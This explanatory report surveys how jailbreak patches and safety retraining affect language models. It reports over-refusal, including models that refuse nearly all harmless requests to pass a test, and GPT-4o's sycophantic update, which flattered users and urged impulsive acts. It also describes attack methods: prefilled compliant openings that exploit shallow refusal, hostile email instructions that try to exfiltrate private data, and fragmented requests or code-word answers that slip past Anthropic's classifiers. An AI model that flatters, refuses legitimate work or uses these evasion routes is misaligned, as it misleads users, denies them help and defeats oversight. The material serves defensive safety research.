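Retraining worked up to a point. On GLM-4-32B, the best acceptable version scored 21.6 out of 100, while a version that failed the over-refusal check scored 48.0. The version that failed closed 43.2% of the gap on help with causing harm, compared with 9.4% for the acceptable one. Of the 73 versions rejected during that search, 69 had become too ready to refuse, as had 84 of the 90 rejected on Qwen. Improving on one kind of harm interfered much less with improving on the others, and about a third of the GLM-4-32B versions improved on all ten kinds.

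The largest safety gains usually came with more refusals, even after agents had tried hundreds of alternatives. This is consistent with the past-tense experiment. Chen and colleagues don't think it proves a limit, since a longer search might find a method that makes the model safer without more refusals.

They also ran a smaller trial on a production-grade model, an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing and testing training data. The best version of the data had about 2,400 examples. The model trained on it passed the checks for over-refusal and scored 65% on a simulated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the model Anthropic released. The score covers all ten faults together, so it doesn't show how much the training helped against jailbreaks alone.

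An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, compared with the $150 an hour the researchers paid human experts. If the approach works on large models in regular use, it could reduce the staff time that makes up most of the cost of a patch. The researchers didn't test whether the fixes last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a commercial model would often go through.

### Attacks that the training did not cover

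The agents did much worse when they could practise on only one jailbreak test. In a separate experiment on Phi-4-mini, three teams of eight agents each worked on a different test. A typical agent's best method closed 69% of the gap on HarmBench, 24% on JailbreakBench and 79% on StrongREJECT. But when Chen and colleagues tried each team's winning method on three tests that the team had not used, the scores barely moved on average.

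The agents also found that a model could score well on a single test by refusing everything. On StrongREJECT, methods that failed the over-refusal check closed 95.2% of the gap, compared with 43.1% for methods that passed. In the worst case, the retrained model answered 6% of harmless requests, when the rules required at least 58%.

Other fixes transfer better to attacks that the training did not include. Park and colleagues used ASGuard to train Llama against past-tense requests, then tested it on two other attacks. The success rate fell from 15% to 1% for an attack that adds a string of text to the request, and from 30% to 15% for one called LogiBreak. Some of the drop may come from the model refusing anything suspicious more readily, since its over-refusal had more than doubled.

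A fix can even weaken the model against simpler requests. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama against the added-text attack, using training data with 30% refusals, the attack's success rate fell from 15% to 2%. But the model then refused only 66.1% of openly toxic prompts, down from 88.5%. Fine-tuning against LogiBreak stopped that attack completely but lowered the refusal rate for toxic prompts to 59.3%. Over-refusal fell to about 2% in both cases, whereas it rose after fine-tuning against past-tense requests. A team that tested only the reported jailbreak and the over-refusal rate would have missed the drop in refusals of toxic prompts.

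One reason for poor transfer is that a refusal can depend on just the first few words of the answer. A language model chooses each token in light of the ones before it, so the probability of a whole answer *y* to a prompt *x* splits into two parts:

*p*(*y* | *x*) = *p*(opening | *x*) × *p*(rest | *x*, opening).

Training on short refusals that all start in much the same way can make a model much less likely to begin a harmful answer, while barely changing how often it finishes one it has begun. Suppose a jailbreak gets a compliant opening 60% of the time, and the model goes on to give the full harmful answer in 90% of those cases, so the attack succeeds 54% of the time. If retraining cuts the rate of compliant openings to 2%, the success rate falls to 1.8%. If a new phrasing then brings that rate back to 50%, the attack succeeds 45% of the time, because the model still continues in 90% of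 those cases.

Researchers call this shallow refusal. It is especially risky in services that let customers write the start of the model's answer, because a customer can supply a compliant opening. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a comparison of open and commercial models, warns about such features and calls for safeguards in the service itself. A developer could also train the model on answers that start to comply and then refuse, so that it learns to stop partway through.

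### Reasoning lost to safety training

Safety training can also cost a model some of its ability to reason. In the notation of *SAVeR²* (2026), a recent paper on reducing this loss, the change is

Δ = *J*(θ) − *J*(θ<sub>0</sub>).

*J* is the model's score on reasoning tests, and θ<sub>0</sub> and θ are its weights before and after safety training. If Δ is negative, the score fell after safety training, and the size of that drop is the "safety tax".

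Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, tested safety retraining on three open reasoning models, which write out a long train of thought before they answer. All three came from the same 32-billion-parameter base model. They fine-tuned each model on 1,000 harmful questions, going through the data five times, and used two datasets. One paired each question with a short, fixed piece of thinking and a refusal, while the other, from a project called SafeChain, had long trains of thought. They then measured how often the models gave harmful answers to new questions, and how well they did on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions.

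| Model | Training data | Harmful answers, before and after | GPQA score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | Short refusals | 60.4% → 0.8% | 58.6 → 35.4 |
| s1.1-32B | Long reasoning | 60.4% → 30.8% | 58.6 → 51.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Short refusals | 50.7% → 6.3% | 55.6 → 40.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Long reasoning | 50.7% → 42.1% | 55.6 → 54.6 |
| LIMO-32B | Short refusals | 29.5% → 1.2% | 49.5 → 34.9 |
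| LIMO-32B | Long reasoning | 29.5% → 30.5% | 49.5 → 41.4 |

Training on short refusals made the models much safer but much worse at reasoning. For s1.1-32B, the average score on GPQA and two mathematics tests fell from 63.4 to 32.5, below the 40.8 that the base model scored before its reasoning training. The safety training took ten minutes on eight GPUs, about 1.3 GPU-hours, so even a short fine-tune can undo much of a model's earlier training.

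Retraining on long reasoning harmed the models' reasoning less than retraining on short refusals, but it also left them less safe. LIMO-32B lost eight points on GPQA and still gave slightly more harmful answers than before, so a loss of reasoning ability doesn't show that a fix has worked.

The DeepSeek model lost only one point when retrained on the SafeChain data. A larger DeepSeek model had written that data, and Huang and colleagues suspect that training on answers that resemble a model's own disrupts it less. This fits Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that models forget less when training keeps their answers close to their old ones.

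The experiment probably exaggerates the side effects of a careful patch. The training data included no ordinary examples alongside the safety data, and every short refusal came with the same brief thinking, which may have taught the models to think briefly about everything. The experiment also tested only undisguised harmful questions, so the very low rates of harmful answers don't show that the models could resist a jailbreak.

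Later methods try to reduce the loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one that freezes the parameters that matter most for reasoning. It also cites work that found a better balance with shorter trains of thought, so short reasoning may not have caused the damage in Huang and colleagues' experiment. *SAVeR²* fine-tunes a model on examples of reasoning about safety, selects moderately difficult examples, and then uses reinforcement learning with rewards that can be checked automatically.

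*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that such methods reduce the loss of capability but don't eliminate it. It also reports that reinforcement learning from human feedback made older chat models worse at translation, reading comprehension and question answering. Model merging limited these losses the most.

### A commercial model that reportedly kept its abilities

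In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) say Google DeepMind used adversarial training to make Gemini harder to attack "without noticeable degradations in model performance on other tasks". They accept that academic papers have often found such losses, but say developers can avoid them with enough effort.

Their work concerns prompt injection. In a typical test, Gemini summarises emails, one of which contains hidden instructions to send private information to the attacker. The attack succeeds only if the model makes a particular function call (a command to other software) that contains the private information. A program can check this, which leaves less room for argument than asking a judge whether an answer is harmful.

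An automated attacker improves the hidden instructions over many attempts, using invented emails and private details. Google ran such attacks on Gemini 2.0 and used what it learned to train Gemini 2.5. It tested the model without the other safeguards in Google's products.

This is good evidence that losses are avoidable in a large commercial model, though it comes from the developer, and "noticeable" depends on what the developer measured. Prompt injection may also be an easier case than jailbreaks. A model can usually resist a hidden instruction by ignoring it and finishing the user's task, so it can learn to do this and stay helpful. Resisting a jailbreak usually means refusing, which makes over-refusal a greater risk.

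To defend against jailbreaks, developers can train a model to give the safe part of an answer and leave out the rest, an approach sometimes called safe completion. For example, a question about a dangerous chemical might get advice on storage and first aid but no instructions for making it. Training this way teaches the model a helpful response to borderline requests. The model still has to recognise which details are dangerous, and a jailbreak can interfere with that judgement just as it can interfere with a refusal.

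Google DeepMind doesn't claim that training makes Gemini secure. Many defences that work against a fixed set of attacks fail once attackers adapt, and Shi and colleagues found that small changes to an attack were often enough. They also found that models that follow instructions better can be easier to attack, because they follow the attacker's instructions better too. They recommend adversarial training as one of several layers of defence.

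### Why comparing different models says little about retraining

Models' results vary widely in published rankings. Scale AI tested 26 models released between May 2024 and April 2025 on 500 of Fortress's hostile prompts and their harmless counterparts. Experts had written four to seven yes-or-no questions for each hostile prompt, such as whether the response named specific ingredients for an explosive. Three language models answered each question, and the risk score is the percentage of questions to which at least two answered yes.

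Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest risk score, 14.1, but refused 21.8% of the harmless prompts, more than any other model. DeepSeek-R1 refused only 0.6% of them and had the highest risk score, 78.1. Lower risk generally went with more refusals of harmless prompts, but the relationship was inconsistent. OpenAI's o1 had a risk score of 21.7 and refused 5.2%, while Gemini 1.5 Pro did poorly on both measures.

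These results don't show how many extra refusals a given gain in safety causes, because the models differ in their pre-training data, size, reasoning ability and post-training, and some may have had filters around them when Scale AI tested them. The results also don't include scores for the same models before their safety training. When Anthropic replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, over-refusal fell and the risk score rose, but nobody outside the company can say which of the many changes was responsible.

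The choice of prompts also affects the ranking. Scale AI's experts developed the prompts by attacking models, and a model may look worse if it resembles the ones they attacked. Scale AI used models from several companies to limit this problem. Each attack was a single message, so the scores are weak evidence about jailbreaks that develop over a conversation.

Reasoning models show how misleading such comparisons can be. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* compared 32 open models in January 2026 and found that the three safest were all reasoning models, which it attributes to their ability to reason and check their own answers. But Huang and colleagues compared a base model with a reasoning model made from it and found that harmful answers rose from 16.7% to 60.4%. These results can both be right, because the safest models in the ranking had also had other training, and a ranking can't separate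 its effects from those of learning to reason.

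## What went wrong when deployed models were updated?

Updates to commercial models provide less clear evidence than controlled experiments, because developers usually change many things at once and disclose only some of the changes, but they involve large models in everyday use. No developer seems to have released a jailbreak fix on its own and reported everything else that changed. The closest public cases are general updates after which a model also became harder to jailbreak. Other updates had well-documented side effects but weren't safety fixes.

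### GPT-4 between March and June 2023

In 2023 OpenAI offered software developers two snapshots of GPT-4, one from March and one from June. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the two versions on the same tasks, and did likewise for the older GPT-3.5.

To test safety, the researchers wrote 100 sensitive questions that a model shouldn't answer directly. They asked each question plainly and again inside a popular jailbreak that has the model play an amoral chatbot. They labelled all the responses by hand.

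| What the researchers measured in GPT-4 | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive questions answered, plain wording | 21% | 5% |
| Sensitive questions answered, with the jailbreak | 78% | 31% |
| Opinion survey questions answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Numbers correctly identified as prime or not | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Programs that ran as delivered and passed their tests | 52% | 10% |
| The same programs without the surrounding text | 52% | 70% |
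| Questions needing several searches, answered through an outside tool | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| Medical licensing questions answered correctly | 86.6% | 82.4% |

The jailbreak worked much less often in June, but several other results look alarming. One was a drop in the number of working programs, which was caused by formatting. The researchers had asked for code only and sent each answer straight to a website that tests programs. The June version added quotation marks that a chat window uses to display code neatly, which stopped the programs from running. With those marks removed, the June version solved more problems than the March one. The update would therefore have broken a company's product that ran the answers automatically, even though a person reading them would have seen an improvement.

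The prime number result also doesn't clearly show that GPT-4 got worse. The paper's first version reported that accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, the figures quoted in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. But all 500 numbers in that test were prime. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a commentary on the paper, describes a further test on 500 non-prime numbers. The March version almost always answered that a number was prime, and the June version almost always answered that it wasn't. On this evidence, neither version could tell whether a number was prime, and the update changed only which answer the model usually gave.

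Chen and colleagues then added 500 non-primes of their own, which produced the scores in the table. The March version scored 84%, compared with 50% for guessing, but a model could score about the same by answering "not prime" when a number was even or ended in 5, and "prime" otherwise. This is because the added non-primes were drawn at random from the range 1,000 to 20,000, where about two-thirds of non-primes are even or end in 5. The last digit didn't help in the commentary's test, because its numbers had no factors below 30.

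The researchers had asked GPT-4 to reason step by step, but the June version no longer did so, and its average answer to the prime number questions shrank from 638 characters to 4. The commentary confirms this but treats it as a change in behaviour, and reports no evidence that GPT-4 had lost capabilities. A change in behaviour can still break the prompts a business relies on.

Outsiders couldn't see what OpenAI had changed, so they could only infer the causes. Chen and colleagues think the June version probably had a stronger safety layer, and suggest it had become worse at following instructions. Some of their evidence for the second claim is weak. The share of answers that followed an instruction to reply yes or no in square brackets fell from 99.5% to 0.5%, but the June version did use the brackets and failed because it capitalised the first letter.

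GPT-3.5's resistance to the jailbreak barely improved over the same three months, with its answer rate falling only from 100% to 96%. Yet the share of its programs that ran as delivered fell from 22% to 2%, also because of added text, and its score on prime numbers rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. Large changes can therefore happen without much progress against jailbreaks, and safety training probably didn't cause GPT-4's formatting fault. The drop in survey answers is more likely to be a side effect of safety training, because the June version declined to give opinions, saying it was an AI, though OpenAI may have intended that change.

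Customers could avoid the new behaviour by staying on the March snapshot, but according to the commentary, OpenAI kept old snapshots for only a few months.

### Flattery in GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

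OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and more recent data. OpenAI had assessed the changes individually and judged each one beneficial.

One change added a reward based on whether users gave answers a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. In reinforcement learning, the developer combines several rewards, and their weights affect which answers the model learns to prefer. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. With a weight of 0.8 on the main reward and 0.2 on approval, the frank answer scores higher overall, by 0.74 to 0.66. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68, even though both rewards are sensible on their own and the developer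 hasn't rewarded flattery directly.

OpenAI's automated tests of the update before release generally gave good results, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users. The company decided that the positive results outweighed the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

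By Sunday 27 April, users' reactions and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm quickly, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults. OpenAI has not published measurements of how much the prompt change helped in the meantime.

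The update almost certainly caused the sycophancy, but OpenAI is less sure which part of it was responsible. In its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A few days later, it gave an early assessment that the changes may have combined to weaken the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Memory seemed to make the problem worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

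OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's personality or honesty block future releases, even when other results are good. It also planned to give some users early access to new versions. These steps add work to each release, and a jailbreak fix that changes the main model might have to go through them too.

### Goblins in GPT-5.1 and later models

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar. The company checked for verbal habits and found that ChatGPT was using the word "goblin" 175% more often than before and "gremlin" 52% more often, mostly in metaphors. The fault was stylistic and came from training unrelated to safety, but OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its cause in more detail than the public accounts of the other cases here.

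ChatGPT then let users choose a personality, and the system prompt for one option, "Nerdy", asked for playful language. After mentions of goblins rose further in GPT-5.4, OpenAI found that Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions. Mentions were about 78 times as frequent with Nerdy as without it. The other third of the mentions came from responses to users who hadn't chosen Nerdy, so its system prompt couldn't be the whole explanation.

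OpenAI next examined its reinforcement learning by comparing the rewards for answers to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward for the Nerdy personality scored answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI had applied that reward only when the Nerdy system prompt was present, but as training continued, mentions increased by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it.

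The habit could also pass from one round of training to the next, because developers sometimes reuse answers from reinforcement learning as examples for later fine-tuning. OpenAI found many examples mentioning goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with an unusual number mentioning raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause. It used the words even more than GPT-5.4 did, although OpenAI never released it with the Nerdy personality. Employees noticed the problem when they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. OpenAI then added an instruction to the tool's developer prompt, a kind of system prompt, to suppress the words.

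The evidence for the cause is strong, because OpenAI could inspect the reward and follow the behaviour through training. The cause is still partly inferred, because OpenAI doesn't report training a second model without the reward to see how much of the habit remained. The evidence for how much the reused answers contributed is weaker than the evidence for the reward's role.

### Regressions that developers disclose

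Developers often report a new model's safety scores next to those of older models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) compares GPT-5.1 Instant with two earlier versions of GPT-5 Instant. Each score below is the share of responses that didn't break OpenAI's policies, so higher is better. The jailbreak test inserts known jailbreaks into requests for forbidden content. The other tests use conversations that earlier models had handled badly, and the results don't represent ordinary use.

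| Test | GPT-5 Instant, August 2025 | GPT-5 Instant, October 2025 | GPT-5.1 Instant, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 68.3% | 85.0% | 97.6% |
| Harassment | 68.3% | 74.5% | 83.6% |
| Hate | 74.0% | 80.6% | 89.7% |
| Sexual content | 78.2% | 95.1% | 91.7% |
| Violent content | 82.9% | 95.3% | 93.8% |
| Mental health | 25.1% | 94.4% | 88.3% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 68.8% | 98.6% | 94.5% |

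Between October and November, failures on the jailbreak test fell from 15% to 2.4%, while failures on the mental health test roughly doubled, from 5.6% to 11.7%. OpenAI calls the mental health result a slight regression. In a small trial with real users, responses about mental health appeared to improve slightly, but bad responses are so rare in ordinary use that the result was uncertain. Responses involving emotional reliance appeared to get worse in the trial, though this result was also uncertain.

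By contrast, in the earlier update, from August to October, the jailbreak score rose by almost 17 points and none of the 13 text safety categories that OpenAI reports became worse. However, the addendum includes no measure of over-refusal, so some of the gains could come from the model refusing more readily.

Making a model more willing to answer can lower its safety scores. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) describes an update that reduced "unnecessary dead ends" and caveats. According to the *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), the score for sexual content fell from 92.6% to 86.6% compared with GPT-5.2 Instant, and the score for self-harm fell from 92.3% to 89.5%, but the score for non-violent illegal behaviour rose from 83.2% to 92.1%. An OpenAI spokesperson told VentureBeat that the model didn't support adult content, so the lower score for sexual content doesn't seem to reflect a change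 in what OpenAI wanted to allow.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant anyway, relying on safeguards around the model in ChatGPT to reduce forbidden sexual content. It saw no increase in bad responses about self-harm during trials with users, and said it would investigate why these results differed from those of its other tests.

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025) shows a similar pattern. The model scored 33.5% higher than Gemini 2.0 Flash for following instructions while remaining safe, but automated tests found 8.7% more policy violations in answers to text and 12.9% more in answers to images. Google had trained the model to answer some prompts that older models wrongly refused. Its staff checked the flagged answers and found that most of the apparent losses in safety were false alarms or fairly mild, such as hateful language in historical fiction. Testers outside the development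 team found the new model about as safe as the older one.

Some apparent regressions are only faults in the test. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 shows the score for hate falling from 94.3% to 86.8%. OpenAI traced the drop to requests to translate hateful text, and its policies allow such translations. The score for extremism also fell, from 100% to 92.5%, although OpenAI says most of the model's regressions weren't statistically significant.

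None of these documents shows why a particular score fell, because the developers don't publish separate results for each change. When a regression appears in a system card, the developer had a test for it and decided to release the model, sometimes with another safeguard in place.

### When the average improves but many users lose

A score can also hide regressions within a category. Researchers call an item that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong a negative flip. For a test with *N* items, the negative flip rate is

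NFR = (number of items that were right before and are wrong now) / *N*.

Suppose 1,000 customers each use a model for one task, and the old version does 800 of the tasks correctly. The new version fixes 110 of the 200 failures but fails on 100 tasks that used to work. The developer sees accuracy rise from 80% to 81%, but 100 customers find that their product has stopped working, which is a negative flip rate of 10%.

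The change in accuracy depends only on the difference between the two kinds of flip:

new accuracy − old accuracy = positive flip rate − negative flip rate.

Here the update fixed 11% of tasks, which is its positive flip rate. An update with 1% positive flips and no negative ones would give the same one-point improvement and be much better for existing customers.

*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) measured negative flips, which are items that an old model got right and its update got wrong, in several families of open models. One comparison was between Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2, both fine-tuned for the same tasks. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of language understanding, accuracy rose only from 72.74% to 72.91%, but 10.27% of all items flipped from right to wrong. That was about one in seven of the old model's correct answers. On a school mathematics test, accuracy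 rose from 24.45% to 33.09%, but 8.49% of all items flipped from right to wrong.

The medical questions in the GPT-4 study show the same pattern. Accuracy fell by only 4.2 points, but 12.2% of the answers changed. The negative flip rate, the share of answers that went from right to wrong, was therefore between 4.2% and 8.2%. It would be 8.2% if no answer changed from one wrong answer to another.

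Some flips come from chance variation in a model's answers rather than from the update. Chen and colleagues checked for this with GPT-3.5's answers to the opinion survey. Two runs of the same version disagreed on 2.8% of questions in March and 7.0% in June, while the March and June versions disagreed with each other on 27%. Developers counting negative flips should therefore run each version more than once.

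To reduce the flips, Echterhoff and colleagues train a compatibility adapter, a small set of extra weights for one task. It starts as a copy of the new model's adapter. In further training, it learns from the new model where its own predictions are correct and from the old model where they are wrong. In the Llama comparison on HellaSwag, the compatibility adapter cut negative flips by 40%, to about 6.1% of the items, and raised accuracy to 79.53%. It helped much less when the new model was far better than the old one. On the mathematics test, for example, it lowered accuracy in an update from a very weak version of Microsoft's Phi.

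These experiments replaced the whole underlying model, which is a much larger change than a patch fine-tune, so a patch might cause fewer flips. A developer can count them the same way, by giving the old and new versions the same harmless requests and listing those that only the old version answered. The list will show which customers are affected even if the patch moves refusals from one set of requests to another and the overall over-refusal rate stays at 5%.

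### Evidence about jailbreak fixes

To learn what a jailbreak fix breaks, a developer would have to train two versions of a model that differ only in the jailbreak examples, and compare them. Neither the GPT-4 study nor the GPT-5.1 addendum reports such a comparison. Both report better jailbreak resistance and some worse results. The jailbreak training could plausibly have caused the worse results, because it changes weights that the model also uses for other tasks, but other training could have caused them instead. OpenAI says it often tests small training changes separately before combining them, so it may have unpublished comparisons of this kind. The GPT-4o update is a reason to test the combined model too.

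The cases also can't show how often updates go wrong, because outsiders mostly hear about the failures. In May 2025, OpenAI said it had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT over the previous year and described rolling back only one.

A jailbreak fix would be harder to undo than the GPT-4o update. OpenAI could return to the earlier model because it was safer than the new one. If the new version had also fixed a serious jailbreak, the rollback would have brought the jailbreak back, so OpenAI would have needed a guardrail in place before restoring the old weights. Side effects can also outlast the version that introduced them. If a patched model refuses too much and the developer trains the next model on its answers, that model could learn the same habit, as GPT-5.5 seems to have done with goblins.

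Developers cannot count on users to find every side effect. Millions of people could notice GPT-4o's flattery within days, but few would notice a model becoming slightly worse at handling emergencies. OpenAI found such a loss in GPT-5.3 Instant with a test of 5,000 health conversations. The overall score fell by only 1.3 points, but the score on criteria for when to ask for more information before sending someone to emergency care fell by 10.1%.

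## How fast and cheap is a guardrail, and how does it fail?

A developer can retrain a small classifier with a few hours of computing, and an efficient one adds about 1% to the cost of running the main model. A classifier can't cause a regression like GPT-4o's flattery, but it blocks some harmless requests, and determined attackers have repeatedly found ways past classifiers.

### From written rules to a working classifier

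*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) explains how Anthropic builds its classifiers, starting from a "constitution", a written list of topics to block and topics to allow. For chemical weapons, the blocked topics include purifying restricted chemicals and producing them in quantity. The allowed topics include school chemistry and the safe storage of household products. The allowed list is essential for keeping false positives down, because it gives the classifier harmless examples that resemble the harmful ones.

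A language model without safety training then writes requests and answers on all these topics, and another model removes any refusals. The researchers create more examples by translating and rewording these, applying known jailbreak techniques, and having a model invent new attacks. Finally, they add ordinary harmless conversations and fine-tune a language model on the labelled collection. To cover a new danger, they can edit the rules and generate new examples without waiting to collect real attacks.

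The trained classifier scores how likely each text is to be harmful, and the developer chooses the threshold at which the system blocks it. Suppose a harmless question about pesticides scores 0.6 and a disguised request about weapons scores 0.7. A threshold of 0.5 blocks both, 0.65 blocks only the second, and 0.8 blocks neither. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for their input and output classifiers and kept the one that blocked the most attacks within set limits on false positives. For example, refusals could rise by at most half a percentage point in longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats with ChatGPT.

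Changing a guardrail's threshold is the fastest fix available because it requires no training. But moving the threshold to catch more attacks also blocks more harmless requests, whereas training on better examples can reduce both missed attacks and wrongly blocked requests.

### The first constitutional classifiers

Anthropic tested two versions of the system in different ways, and people often quote the results together. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a prototype, and about 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to find one. They had to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions, and none of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten with even half the detail of an unguarded model's. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which was too much for a commercial product.

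The later version was practical, but it covered only chemical weapons, and Sharma and colleagues tested it with automated attacks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 14% of the attacks alone and more than 95% with the classifiers. On 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. When the researchers applied the same improvements to the broader rules that the human attackers had faced, the false positive rate was about 1.74%. A classifier that covers more topics is likely to flag more harmless requests.

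The classifiers added 23.7% to the computing cost. Most of this probably came from processing users' inputs, because they averaged about 19,300 tokens, while answers averaged only about 600.

Sharma and colleagues also compared safety training with classifiers on a sample of the human attackers' prompts. A model without safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them, and a safety-trained model to about 14%. Adding an input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%. The 16% figure is low because many attackers had reworded their questions until they asked for little that was harmful. In preliminary experiments, the researchers had fine-tuned the main model on successful attacks, but the improvement didn't reliably carry over, for instance from ordinary text to code. That was one reason they turned to classifiers.

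In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration version. After participants had sent over 300,000 messages, four people had passed all the levels, and one of them had found a universal jailbreak (The Decoder, 2025). The effort took an estimated 3,700 hours in total. Jan Leike, an Anthropic researcher, concluded that classifiers help but aren't sufficient on their own.

### A cheap check followed by a stronger one

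Further testing exposed two weaknesses in the original design, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried to fix in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Attackers could scatter pieces of a forbidden request through a longer text, so the input classifier didn't recognise it. They could also have the model answer in code words, which the output classifier didn't flag because it hadn't seen the question.

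Anthropic's researchers therefore replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the request. It was harder to fool but cost 50% more to run, because a larger model checked the answers. To reduce the cost, they put a cheaper classifier in front of it. This first classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the second, so it can raise many false alarms without itself refusing any requests.

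If the first check costs *c*<sub>1</sub>, the second costs *c*<sub>2</sub>, and the first passes on a share *e* of exchanges, the average cost is

*C* = *c*<sub>1</sub> + *e* × *c*<sub>2</sub>.

In their first two-stage system, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the stronger second one and sent it about 10% of traffic. On average, the system therefore used 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute needed to run the second classifier on all traffic, and the first classifier accounted for about three-quarters of that.

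The final version replaces the first classifier with a probe on the main model's activations. The main model computes these anyway, so the probe only has to multiply them by learned weights and add up the results. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, this takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. The first check then uses almost no extra compute. The probe passes 5.5% of traffic to the second check, so average compute falls to about 0.055, an eighth of the previous figure.

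Training the probe is less simple, because each label covers a whole exchange. A conversation that ends with weapons advice may begin with a greeting, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for treating the greeting as harmless. Cunningham and colleagues first average the probe's scores over 16 tokens at a time, so that a single odd word can't trigger an alarm. They then weight the errors, using

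*L* = Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *w*<sub>*t*</sub> × error<sub>*t*</sub>, with *w*<sub>*t*</sub> = exp(*z*<sub>*t*</sub>) / Σ<sub>*k*</sub> exp(*z*<sub>*k*</sub>).

Here *z*<sub>*t*</sub> is the averaged score at token *t*, and a higher score means the text looks more harmful. If the scores at three points are −4, −2 and 3, the third gets over 99% of the weight, so the probe is barely penalized for scoring the opening as harmless. In a harmless conversation, the same weighting puts nearly all the penalty on any confident false alarm.

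For an exchange that the probe passes on, the system combines the two scores:

*z*<sub>final</sub> = 0.55 × *z*<sub>probe</sub> + 0.45 × *z*<sub>classifier</sub>.

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the combined score is −0.25, and a threshold of zero would let the answer through. Combining the two helps because they make different mistakes. In tests on recorded attacks, two outside classifiers' scores agreed more closely with each other than the probe's scores did with an outside classifier's.

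| System | Computing cost, with the older design at 100 | Serious weaknesses found | Attack attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

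A serious weakness here is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, estimates that the final system would add roughly 1% to computing if it guarded Claude Opus 4. This fits the table, since 3.5% of the original 23.7% is about 0.8%.

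On a like-for-like comparison, refusals fell by about a third, which is much less than the 87% Anthropic reports. Anthropic compares 0.05% with the 2025 figure of 0.38 points, but when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design, it refused only 0.073% of traffic. The 0.05% comes from a month in which the new system ran alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a "shadow" test. Anthropic calls it the refusal rate on harmless queries, but it counts all flagged traffic, some of which may have been harmful.

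The red-teaming result is encouraging but rests on a small number of discovered weaknesses. At the older design's rate, attackers would have found about 3.7 serious weaknesses in 198,000 attempts. If attempts were independent, that rate would still produce one or none about 12% of the time. The rewards, questions and guarded models also changed between some of the tests.

Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in the 1,736 hours of testing. The previous system, which used two classifiers in sequence, had passed the same kind of test. Experts outside the reward programme later found universal jailbreaks for it, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

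### Adapting to an attack after seeing it once

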